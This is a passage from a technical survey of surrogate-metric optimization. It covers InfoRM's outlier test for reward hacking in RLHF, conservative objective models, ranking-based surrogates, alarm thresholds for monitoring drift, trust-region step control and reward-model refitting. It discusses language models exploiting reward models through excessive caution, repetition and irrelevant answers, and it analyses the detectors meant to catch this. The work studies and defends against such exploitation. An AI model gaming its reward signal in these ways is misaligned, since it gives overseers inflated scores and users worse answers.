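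*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a successor by much the same group, replaces the index with a statistical test. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance between each response's compressed features and those of the starting model's responses. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The test flags responses for which this probability is below 1%, and the share flagged is the warning signal. When four language models were trained against an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Response quality, as judged by GPT-4, also fell markedly late in those runs.

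How well outliers indicate exploitation depends on both the feature space and the distance measure. In the features of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation. In InfoRM's space, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploitative responses from normal ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance.

During training, the 2025 work also reduces the reward by a multiple of the distance. GPT-4 compared the resulting models, and the results here are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The remaining comparisons were ties.

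| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against ordinary reward model | 58.5% / 13.9% | 63.6% / 7.6% |
| InfoRM against ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| InfoRM against mean of an ensemble | 49.2% / 15.3% | 54.3% / 11.8% |
| InfoRM with distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |

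The distance penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some exploitation.

The evidence for detection is less direct than these results suggest. GPT-4 judged which responses were exploitative, using a list of known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The experiments therefore show that outliers match familiar kinds of exploitation as GPT-4 recognizes them, but provide little evidence about kinds that are not on the list.

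The share of flagged responses also needs a baseline. It would be 1% before any optimization if the features were exactly Gaussian. But Miao and colleagues discard extreme reference responses to make the features closer to Gaussian, which shrinks the covariance and can raise the share. Measuring the share on held-back responses from the starting model would give the actual baseline.

A change in only one feature can also be hard to detect from a single distance. With 100 independent features, the average squared distance is 100, and the test flags responses whose squared distance exceeds about 136. If every response moves three standard deviations along one feature, the average rises only to 109, and the flagged share goes from 1% to about 5%. Plotting the features separately would make the change obvious, because the average of that feature over 100 responses would move by 30 standard errors.

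Compression should reduce false alarms like the one for the poem, because the model can discard the difference between verse and prose if it does not affect people's preferences. Compression does not help detect the wrong date, and may make detecting it harder. If the preferences in the training data never depended on whether dates were right, the bottleneck discards that information too, and the representation of the answer with the wrong date ends up close to those of ordinary answers.

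## Conservative surrogates that score unfamiliar outputs low

Suppose a design is a single number x with true value e(x) = x(2 − x), and every measured design lies between 0 and 1. The straight line through the two end points gives the surrogate ê(x) = x. Between 0 and 1, this surrogate underestimates the true value by at most 0.25. Beyond 1, it overestimates by x² − x, so at x = 3 it predicts 3 when the true value is −3. Gradient ascent on the surrogate increases x without limit, although the true value peaks at x = 1.

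An uncertainty estimate could flag x = 3 as unfamiliar, but the predicted score would still be 3. Training a *conservative surrogate* lowers the predicted scores of unfamiliar designs, so that moving to them during ascent does not increase the predicted score.

### Lowering the scores that ascent reaches

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use gradient ascent itself to find the scores that need lowering. Ascent from a measured design tends to end at a design that the surrogate overrates, much as an attacker's search ends at an adversarial example. Their *conservative objective model* (COM) minimizes

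α(A − B) + ½C

where A is the surrogate's average score at the end points of ascent, B is its average score on the measured designs, and C is its mean squared error on the measured designs. Lowering A alone would drag down the scores of familiar designs too, so the loss also raises B.

At each training step, the program

1. draws a batch of measured designs with their true values;
2. runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate from each one;
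3. updates the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss, treating the end points as extra data with no true values.

After training, the search starts from the best measured design, takes 50 ascent steps on the finished surrogate, as in training, and returns the last design. Using the same number of steps keeps the search within the region where training has lowered the scores. The method needs only one surrogate, but every training step includes 50 ascent steps.

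In the one-variable example, let the surrogate keep the line up to x = 1 and continue as 1 + c(x − 1) beyond it. The measured designs do not determine c. If c starts at 1 and the step size is 0.04, ascent from x = 1 ends at x = 3. The penalty lowers the score there, which reduces c, so the next ascent ends closer to 1. Once c reaches zero, ascent stops at x = 1 and the penalty has almost no further effect. The surrogate still gives x = 3 a score of about 1, which is 4 too high, but the search no longer goes there.

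The effect on individual scores is easiest to see if each design has its own freely adjustable score. Let p(x) be the share of measured designs that equal x, and μ(x) the share of ascent end points that do. The part of the loss that depends on ê(x) is

α(μ(x) − p(x)) ê(x) + ½ p(x)(ê(x) − e(x))²

and setting its derivative to zero gives

ê(x) = e(x) + α(1 − μ(x)/p(x))

Suppose ordinary designs make up 95% of the data and unusual ones 5%, while ascent ends at each kind half the time. With α = 0.1, the surrogate scores the unusual designs 0.9 too low and the ordinary ones 0.05 too high. A conservative surrogate can therefore score familiar designs slightly too high. If a design is absent from the data, p is zero and the formula sets no lower limit on its score. In practice, the fall in its score is limited because the network is smooth and ascent stops going there.

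### Setting the strength of the penalty

If α is too small, the surrogate still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, ascent can't leave the data. The right value also depends on the scale of the true metric, and a designer who can't measure new designs has no direct way to tune it. Trabucco and colleagues therefore rescale the true values to a standard deviation of 1 and replace the fixed weight with a constraint: minimize the squared error subject to

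A − B ≤ τ

The program raises α while A − B exceeds τ and lowers it towards zero otherwise. The value of τ was 0.5 for all designs made of continuous numbers and 2 for all sequences. With τ = 0.5, the surrogate is allowed to predict that 50 steps of ascent improve a random measured design by at most half a standard deviation on average.

This number is easier to choose than α, but choosing it still requires guessing how much improvement is realistic. Trabucco and colleagues report that larger values of τ made the search more stable, which is surprising because a larger τ permits higher scores on unfamiliar designs.

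Conservative objective models (COMs) adapt conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020 for offline reinforcement learning. A Q-value estimates the total future reward after taking a particular action in a particular state. A program that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour tends to pick actions whose Q-values are too high, and it can't correct the estimates by trying those actions. Conservative Q-learning lowers the Q-values of actions the program would choose and raises those of actions in the record. COMs replace the chosen actions with the end points of gradient ascent on the surrogate, and their main proof follows the one for conservative Q-learning.

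### What the theory guarantees

If the surrogate's scores can be adjusted freely, they are below the true metric at the end points of ascent by an average of exactly αχ², where χ² is the distance measure used earlier for reward hacking, taken here between the end points and the data. The surrogate therefore scores the end points too low on average whenever their distribution differs from that of the data. In the example with unusual designs, χ² is 4.26 and the average shortfall is 0.43.

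Trabucco and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. They assume a very wide network, whose training is nearly linear, and a surrogate that can change much more steeply than the true metric. Under these assumptions, if α is large enough, the surrogate's average score at the end points of ascent is no higher than their average true value.

Like average accuracy, a guarantee that holds on average does not rule out overestimating the top-scoring design. If a surrogate scores nine designs 1 too low and a tenth 5 too high, its scores are still 0.4 too low on average. For a single returned design, the bound needs an extra allowance that grows with the design's distance from the other end points. The paper's introduction contains the stronger claim that COMs never overestimate unfamiliar designs close to the data.

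The theorem requires α to be large enough to cancel the surrogate's overestimates, which nobody can determine without knowing the true values. The algorithm instead sets α from τ, and the proof does not connect τ to the size of those overestimates. Spot-checks against the true metric are therefore needed to tell whether a particular COM scores its champions below their true values.

### Results on Design-Bench

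The same four researchers built *Design-Bench*, a widely used public set of offline design problems. Each problem provides a fixed dataset, usually with the best designs removed, and a separate way to score new designs afterwards. They tested COMs on seven problems.

| Problem | Design | Data provided | Source of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60 measurements of a robot's body | Worst 40% of 25,009 | Simulator |
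| D'Kitty | 56 measurements of a robot's body | Worst 40% of 25,009 | Simulator |
| Hopper | 5,126 weights of a robot's controller | All 3,200 | Simulator |
| Superconductor | Amounts of 86 chemical elements | Worst 80% of 21,263 | Random forest |
| GFP | Protein of 237 amino acids | 5,000 of middling brightness | Neural network |
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | Worst half | Laboratory measurements |
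| UTR | DNA sequence of 50 letters | Worst half of 280,000 | Neural network |

For three of the problems, the "true" score comes from another learned model. The networks for GFP and UTR have rank correlations of about 0.85 and 0.86 with held-out data, so a design can also score well because of their errors.

Each method proposes 128 designs and is usually judged by the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. By this measure, COMs were among the best methods on four of the seven problems. They averaged 0.985 overall, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, which optimized the mean prediction of an ensemble.

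Reporting only the best of 128 designs hides a lot of drift, because the other 127 can be terrible. On Hopper, the best design from ascent on an ordinary surrogate scored 1.035, but the median design scored only 0.092. Someone who could measure only a few of the 128 designs would probably miss the good one. The next table shows median scores.

| Problem | Best design in the data | Ordinary surrogate | Ensemble minimum | COM |
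|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.608 |

The COM did far better on the three robot problems, where the ordinary surrogate led the search to very poor designs. On Superconductor and TF Bind 8, the ordinary surrogate was reliable beyond the data, and the penalty reduced the improvement. The COM's median score, averaged over all seven problems, was 0.590, slightly above the 0.574 for a method that generates designs directly from a desired score.

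The robot results also show how COMs differ from subtracting an ensemble's spread or taking its minimum, which lowers a score only where the members disagree. A COM lowers the score of any output that ascent reaches, including outputs that every ensemble member would have overrated. It does this without evidence that the score is wrong, so it also did worse on the problems where extrapolation worked.

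Trabucco and colleagues also measured the true score after every step of ascent. With an ordinary surrogate, the score reached a good value and then fell quickly. With the COM, it stayed high, so the choice of stopping point mattered much less. This is useful when the designer can't measure the true metric during the search and so can't find the right stopping point.

### Reading a spot-check against a conservative score

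Small errors in either direction are normal for an ordinary surrogate, which is designed to match the true metric. A conservative surrogate is designed to score unfamiliar outputs below their true value, so if a spot-check finds that the true score of such an output is lower still, the penalty for unfamiliarity has failed to prevent an overestimate.

A calculation shows how much more informative such a result is with a conservative surrogate. Suppose both surrogates have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Before drift, on average, the ordinary surrogate is accurate and the conservative one scores 0.6 too low. Drift then raises both surrogates' scores by 0.6 relative to the truth. The table shows how often a spot-check finds a true score below the surrogate's.

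| Surrogate | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 97.7% |
| Conservative | 2.3% | 50% |

One true score below the prediction multiplies the odds of drift by about 22 with the conservative surrogate, but only doubles them with the ordinary one. One true score above the prediction cuts the odds by half with the conservative surrogate and by a factor of 22 with the ordinary one. A run of spot-checks with true scores above the predictions is therefore weaker evidence against drift when the surrogate is conservative, and the surrogate can lose its entire margin of safety before half of the true scores fall below the predictions.

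This comparison uses only whether the true score is above or below the prediction. If the margin were always 0.6, one could subtract it and get the same information from either surrogate. But in a COM, the margin varies between designs and depends on how far ascent has gone. It may be negative for familiar designs, so a true score slightly below the prediction is a much weaker sign of drift for them. Measuring the usual gap on held-out familiar designs provides a baseline for such designs, but champions need separate checks.

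A low conservative score is also ambiguous, because the design may be bad or just unfamiliar. For example, another true metric, e(x) = x(4 − x)/3, is also 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but it peaks at x = 2 with a value of 4/3. The line through the end points is the same for both metrics, and conservative training flattens it beyond x = 1 in the same way. The search correctly stops at the first metric's peak, but under the second metric it misses a design that is a third better, and spot-checks of the proposed designs would not reveal this.

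A designer can partly test whether a conservative surrogate penalizes unfamiliar designs too heavily by holding out the best tenth of the data, training on the rest, and checking whether the surrogate still ranks the held-out designs near the top. This requires no new measurements. If the surrogate ranks them below ordinary designs, the penalty may be too strong. Training a surrogate without the penalty on the same data would show whether the penalty caused the low ranking. The held-out designs may lie closer to the remaining data than a real improvement would, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

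### Training for order instead of level

A common objection to conservative surrogates is that a search doesn't need accurate absolute scores, since shifting every score by the same amount does no harm. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds that a surrogate should match the true metric's gradient and need not match its values.

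A conservative penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar designs relative to familiar ones, which deliberately changes their ranking, whereas subtracting a constant from every score would not. This improves the ranking when the surrogate overrates unfamiliar designs and worsens it otherwise. The penalty is unnecessary if training the surrogate directly to rank designs works well enough without it.

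Fadhel and colleagues build on a gradient-matching loss that takes two measured designs, x and x′, and minimizes

(e(x′) − e(x) − ∫₀¹ ∇ê(x + t(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dt)²

The integral of the surrogate's slope along the straight line between the two designs equals ê(x′) − ê(x). The loss therefore compares differences between scores, so any constant added to every score cancels. It penalizes errors in the surrogate's average slope between two measured designs, but not in its slope beyond them.

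Ranking-based training drops the size of the difference as well. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, put the best 20% of the data in one group and the rest in another. For most training pairs they take a better design x₁ from the first group and a worse one x₂ from the second, and minimize

max(0, 0.4 − (ê(x₁) − ê(x₂)))

The loss is zero once the surrogate scores the better design at least 0.4 above the worse one. In one pair out of ten, both designs come from the top group, so the surrogate also learns to rank good designs against each other. Because ranking does not fix the scale of the scores, the surrogate's outputs are then rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 so that the usual ascent step sizes still work.

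They also offer a theoretical argument for ranking. Their measure of failure is the probability that the surrogate puts a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. If two designs differ in true value by at least γ, the surrogate can reverse them only if it is wrong by at least γ/2 on one of them. This leads to a bound for surrogates trained on squared error:

probability of reversal ≤ (8/γ²) · (mean squared error + terms for limited data)

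When γ is 0.1, the factor is 800, so the bound is uninformative unless the mean squared error is below 0.00125. The corresponding bound for ranking lacks this factor, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking is provably better under certain conditions.

However, the two bounds are not directly comparable. The ranking bound includes a term for the mismatch between the measured designs and the nearly optimal ones. The squared-error bound omits that term because its proof treats half of the data as nearly optimal. Also, a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method's actual error is smaller.

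Lyu and colleagues also show that the mismatch term can grow with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data. A growing upper bound allows the error to grow but does not force it to, so the proof does not establish their claim that no offline method can escape this limit. The impossibility results that Qian and colleagues review are stronger in this respect, because they show that no algorithm can succeed on certain families of problems.

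In their experiment, they trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function, a two-variable test function with three equally good peaks. The surrogate trained on squared error missed at least one peak, while their ranking method recovered all three. But reversals became more common with every method, including theirs, as the test designs moved further from the data, which supports a practical limit on how far a surrogate can be trusted.

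### How accurate the path must be

Qian and colleagues' theorems on accuracy along the trajectory also give a way to judge how much error a search can tolerate. Their first condition, on values, requires ê to be within a fraction β of e for every design that the algorithm evaluates on the surrogate.

Small surrogate errors can do much more harm in a long search than in a short one, at least in the worst case. An example is choosing k items from a list, such as locations for a limited number of sensors, when each added item brings less benefit the more items one already has. The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the item that helps most. With exact values and k = 100, it is guaranteed to get at least 63% of the best possible total. If the surrogate can be wrong by 1%, the guarantee falls to 31%, according to the formula of Qian and colleagues. For k = 10, the same error lowers the guarantee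 only from 65% to 59%.

Their condition for gradient methods ignores level and limits the error in the surrogate's gradient to ζ at every point visited. For a bowl-shaped (convex) function to be minimized, the average of the points visited in T steps is within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the best value, where G is the steepest slope of the true function and D is the width of the search region. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With G = D = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1.

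A conservative surrogate generally fails both conditions once the search leaves the data, because the first condition treats underestimates as just as bad as overestimates, and the penalty changes slopes on purpose. In the metric that peaks at x = 2, the penalty removes a slope that pointed the right way. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so failing them does not mean the search will fail. But they do show that a conservative surrogate gives up following the true metric's path in order to keep the search away from bad regions.

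### Conservative surrogates in later comparisons

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench problems, including a version of the DNA problem with ten-letter sequences. The table shows the best true score among 128 designs and each method's average rank among the 25. The ranking-based method predates the one by Lyu and colleagues.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Average rank |
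|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Ensemble minimum | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 11.6 |
| COM | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Ranking-based training | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

The method in the last row joins measured designs into paths of improving scores and trains a generative model to continue them.

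The average ranks make the COM look much worse than its scores do. Ranking-based training was ahead on all five problems, but Superconductor was the only one where its lead was larger than the standard deviation of either method's scores. The comparison also leaves out Hopper, on which the COM had done especially well. Most of the baseline scores, including the COM's, come from the paper that introduced the ranking-based method, and some of that paper's authors also worked on this comparison.

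The result for Ant is still strong evidence that a search can avoid collapse without an explicit penalty. Ordinary training led to a best score of 0.273, and ranking-based training to 0.920. The reason is unclear, because neither a ranking loss nor squared error prevents high scores on unfamiliar designs.

With very little data, neither ranking-based training nor a conservative objective model (COM) had a clear advantage over an ordinary surrogate. Fadhel and colleagues tested ten methods on three Design-Bench problems and three RNA design problems, giving them only the worst 1% of each dataset. Ranking-based training and ascent on an ordinary surrogate tied with an average rank of 5.17, and the COM did worse at 6.08. The COM beat the ordinary surrogate only on Ant, by 0.908 to 0.734. On TF Bind 8 it lost by 0.438 to 0.782.

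The 0.438 score was the same to three decimals in all four runs and nearly equals the best score in the full TF Bind 8 dataset, 0.439. The searches started from designs in that dataset but did not have their true values. The COM may therefore have kept its starting designs almost unchanged, as too strong a penalty would make it do. Fadhel and colleagues' method had the best average rank, 1.33. It uses the few measured designs to generate artificial functions that resemble the true metric near those designs, trains the surrogate on paths of improving designs along those functions, and then fine-tunes it on the measured designs. Its ranking suggests that when data are scarce, a reasonable assumption about the true metric, here that it is smooth, can help more than caution does.

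All these scores measure how good the final designs were. They don't show whether the conservative predictions were below the true values, which someone would need to know before using a conservative score as an alarm.

### Conservative training of the model itself

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative training led to more reward hacking. However, they made the trained model conservative, not the surrogate. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses human preferences without a separate reward model. The versions differed in β (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), a setting that controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further against the average score of three ordinary reward models. The true metric was accuracy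 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by the gap between the reward models' score and accuracy, each divided by its size at the start of the run, and add up only the positive gaps over the run. The totals rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They report this as a perfect rank correlation with p below 0.05, but three values have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce this one a sixth of the time.

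The gap was also negative for most of each run. As the paper defines it, a negative gap means that the reward models' score had risen less than accuracy, relative to their starting values. This is the opposite of reward hacking, though the paper interprets it as the reward models overestimating performance. The damage measure discards the negative stretches, so it covers only a small part of each run.

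For the version with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that the formula divided by almost zero. The formula adds about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to each starting value before dividing, so the gap would be about −3 million if the model solved no problems at the first evaluation and about 36% at a later one. If so, the most extreme value in the experiment came from an improvement in the true metric.

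Changing β also changed the second stage of training, which had its own penalty for moving away from the DPO model, weighted in proportion to β. A difference between the three versions could therefore come from either stage.

The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes responses less varied and less like the reward models' training data, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three DPO models' outputs were about equally varied, with entropy of 0.81 to 0.82. Sahoo and colleagues also argue formally that entropy falls as β rises, but they end up deriving the reverse. Responses from the version with the highest β were also the closest to the reward models' training data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but with only three versions, this ordering is no less likely to be due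 to chance than the first.

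## Thresholds and responses when a check fails

A spot-check, a rank correlation or an ensemble's spread gives a number, and whoever runs the training has to decide whether it is bad enough to act on. A threshold that is strict enough for one check can be far too loose for a whole run. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in twenty checks is

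1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A team that stops at the first alarm would therefore abandon almost two-thirds of its healthy runs.

### Looking more than once

The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the planned number of checks. With twenty checks, each has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% even if the checks are correlated. But each check becomes less sensitive. If the average true score has Gaussian noise, it has to fall 2.8 standard errors below its expected value to raise an alarm, compared with 1.6 for a single check. The number of checks also has to be fixed in advance.

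Another option is to repeat any failed check on fresh outputs before acting. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the two are independent, both fail by chance 0.25% of the time. Over twenty checks, the chance of at least one such double failure is 4.9%. If a single check catches real drift 80% of the time, the pair catches it 64% of the time, though later checks provide more chances to catch it.

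A *sequential test* lets people check the result after every measurement. Suppose it is acceptable for 1% of outputs to be overrated, but not 10%. The test keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each spot-check that finds an overrated output multiplies the product by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91. The test raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the true rate stays at 1%, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the checks go on. Two overrated outputs in the first 18 checks are enough for an alarm. If the true rate is 10% from the start, the alarm takes about 27 checks on average.

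This test is slow to catch drift that begins late. A hundred clean checks reduce the product to 0.00007, and it would then take six overrated outputs in a row to reach 20. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), a method from 1954 that Mittag and colleagues include in their benchmark, avoids this by limiting how much credit good results can build up:

g ← max(0, g + u − μ − k)

Here u is the latest value of the monitored quantity, μ is its normal average, and k is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when g passes a threshold. For the spot-checks above, one can replace u − μ − k with the logarithm of the multiplier, so that an overrated output adds 2.30 and a clean one subtracts 0.095. With a threshold of 5.3, three overrated outputs raise the alarm if at most 16 clean ones come between the first and the third. False alarms are then at least 200 checks apart on average, but a run that never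 stops will eventually have one.

### Baselines for the same stage of training

These tests assume that the normal value of the monitored quantity stays constant, but it often changes during training. For example, tau falls as outputs become more alike, and an ensemble's spread can rise on unfamiliar outputs that the surrogates still score well on average. A difference between early and late values may then show only that training has progressed.

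Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of error in simulated robots and games. They introduced a fault a third of the way through an episode and tested whether fifteen detectors gave higher scores afterwards. As a control, they ran the same test on episodes without a fault. Eight detectors still separated the periods before and after the supposed fault, because detector scores change during an episode even without one.

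Their solution is a *matched-time* comparison. They run a twin episode with the same random seed but no fault, and compare the two episodes' scores at step 300. In their earlier benchmark, one detector had seemed to score faulty steps higher than normal ones 90% of the time. With matched times, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

An alarm can use the same idea. If μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the score at step t in clean episodes, then

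|u − μ(t)| / σ(t)

measures how unusual a score u is for that step. Compared with a single baseline for the whole episode, this made the detector of Mittag and colleagues slightly more accurate and brought its alarms forward by 16 steps on average.

Their steps are time steps in the operation of a finished controller, so applying the result to stages of training is an analogy, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that in healthy runs the ensemble's spread averages 0.10 at step 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.16 at step 10,000, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A spread of 0.14 at step 1,000 is then four standard deviations above the mean, while 0.17 at step 10,000 is normal. A fixed threshold of 0.15 would miss the abnormal spread and flag the normal one.

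Healthy runs are harder to find in training because nobody can leave the drift out. The best candidates are earlier runs, on similar data and with a similar surrogate, in which the measured true metric kept rising. Nineteen such runs are enough to set a threshold for a whole run, placed just above the highest warning score that occurs in any of them. Separate runs are used to set μ(t) and σ(t). If the next run is healthy and comparable, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the twenty ranks, so the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 1 in 20. Most of the fifteen detectors had thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean steps, which is about 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode.

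### Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain

Engineers often optimize a design on a cheap approximate model and run the detailed simulation only occasionally. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, set out a rule for how far to follow the approximation between simulations. For a true metric e that should rise, a surrogate ê, a current design x and a step s, the rule depends on the ratio

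r = (e(x + s) − e(x)) / (ê(x + s) − ê(x))

In each round, the program

1. finds the step that the surrogate scores highest, among steps no longer than a limit δ;
2. measures e at the new design and computes r;
3. keeps the new design if e has improved, and otherwise stays at x;
4. reduces δ if r is below 0.10, enlarges it if r is above 0.75, and otherwise sets it to the length of the step just tried.

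The *trust region* is the region within δ of the current design. The two thresholds are typical values, but the rule also works with others.

The earlier example, with e(x) = x(2 − x) and the straight-line surrogate ê(x) = x, illustrates the rule. The search starts at x = 0.4 with a limit of 0.4, which it can double or halve.

| Design | Step tried | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Response |
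|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.8 | Move to 0.8, double the limit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.32 | −0.4 | Stay, halve the limit |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.0 | Stay, halve the limit |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2 | Move to 1.0, keep the limit |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.2 | Stay, halve the limit |

Every later step fails too, so the limit shrinks towards zero and the search stays at x = 1, the true peak.

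The ratio tests gradient direction because it uses the same step that the optimizer takes. For a short step up the surrogate's slope, and a true metric smooth enough to have a gradient,

r ≈ (‖∇e‖ / ‖∇ê‖) cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The ratio is positive if they are less than 90° apart and negative if they are further apart. A correlation has no such property, since it compares existing outputs that may differ mainly in ways the next update will not change. In the earlier example with a tau of 0.89, the surrogate preferred the worse version of every recording. A step from the better versions to the worse ones has a predicted gain of 0.05 and an actual loss of 0.05, so the ratio is −1.

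Computing the ratio requires only values of e, so the ratio also works for edit distance, provided the step is long enough to change some transcriptions. A constant offset in the surrogate cancels out. The rule does not penalize a surrogate for predicting too little improvement, so a ratio well above 1 also enlarges the step.

Alexandrov and colleagues show that the search converges to a point where the true slope is zero if some mild conditions hold and the surrogate matches both the value and the gradient of e at the current design. The matching condition is demanding, but it ensures that the ratio is close to 1 for any short enough step, so shrinking the step eventually works. This isn't guaranteed with a learned surrogate. If the ratio stays low however short the step, either the search has reached a peak, as in the example, or the surrogate's slope is wrong. Measuring e at a few points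 around the current design can distinguish the two. If the slope is wrong, Alexandrov and colleagues suggest switching to a more accurate model. They also suggest that a high ratio may justify switching to a model that takes less computation.

For a neural network, s would be a block of weight updates, and e would be measured on the same inputs before and after the block. Noise can then make the ratio unreliable. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a block will raise average PESQ by 0.02, and the changes in individual recordings have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 recordings, the standard error of the ratio is 1, which is too large for the ratio to be useful. With 10,000 recordings, it is 0.1. Longer blocks have larger predicted gains and need fewer measurements, but they allow more damage before the next check.

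When a block fails, restarting from the old weights with a shorter block is safer than moving the weights part of the way back towards their old values. Alexandrov and colleagues explain that moving part of the way back may not help, because the first update in the block may have improved e before later updates followed the surrogate in another direction. The straight line from the old weights to the final ones therefore need not improve e, even at its start.

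### Refitting on current outputs

If the surrogate's slope is wrong, the surrogate has to change. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, made this part of normal training after their frozen Quality-Net had begun to mislead a denoiser within a few iterations. In each round, they

1. run the denoiser f on noisy recordings;
2. compute the true metric for each output and train the surrogate on these labels;
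3. freeze the surrogate and train f against it.

The surrogate minimizes the two-term loss given at the outset for PESQ surrogates that train alongside the denoiser. With the metric rescaled so that 1 is the best score, the denoiser minimizes

(ê(f(x), y) − 1)²

where x is a noisy recording and y its clean original. The method resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to recognize another's outputs as fake. The difference is in the labels: an ordinary adversarial network would label every denoised recording 0, while MetricGAN uses its measured score.

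The MetricGAN test used 2,000 recordings with unfamiliar noises. Average PESQ was 1.628 before denoising, 2.033 after training with the standard loss, which penalizes absolute errors, and 2.133 with MetricGAN. An ordinary adversarial network reached 2.002. Fifteen listeners also preferred MetricGAN to both alternatives. The comparison did not include a frozen surrogate, so it does not show how much of the 0.1 gain over the standard loss came from refitting.

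Refitting works because each update uses only the surrogate's slope at the current outputs. If the true metric is e(x) = x(2 − x), a straight line fitted to measurements just either side of x = 0.4 has the correct slope there, 1.2. The same line predicts a score of 3.76 at x = 3, where the true value is −3, but this error does no harm if the search takes a short step and then refits. Near x = 0.9 the new slope is 0.2, and beyond x = 1 it is negative, so the search turns back toward the maximum at x = 1.

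To be "locally right", however, a surrogate must also match the true metric's slope, and the purely local surrogate of Patel and colleagues did not match it well enough. Adding labelled examples from beyond the current outputs, as their combined method did, can help.

Xu, Strake and Fingscheidt (2021), in *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet*, alternated less often, training the denoiser for one pass through the data and then refitting the surrogate for one pass. This raised PESQ by about 0.1 on synthetic test recordings over a strong denoiser trained on squared error. Before the alternating stage, the surrogate's estimates for denoised speech were off by about 0.3 on average, so PESQ improved despite an initial error in level three times the size of the gain.

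Alternating training can be unstable, because each network keeps changing the problem the other is solving. An earlier version of Xu and colleagues' system was unstable in this way and did not improve PESQ on synthetic recordings. To prevent this, they averaged the denoiser's gradients over a whole pass and updated its weights only once per pass, at most 13 times in all. In effect, they refitted the surrogate after every update.

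### Updating reward models during training

People can't label every response a language model writes during training, so several recent methods update the reward model without new human labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original comparisons. They note that a reward model too simple to fit human preferences everywhere will fit them best where its training data are, and that even unlimited data from the starting model will not make it fit the current model's responses equally well. They therefore retrain it with each comparison weighted by

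w = (π(z₁) π(z₂)) / (π₀(z₁) π₀(z₂))

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to each response. Comparisons between responses that the current model is likely to write then count for more. They retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also change the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the latest model instead of the original one, since the reward model should now be accurate there.

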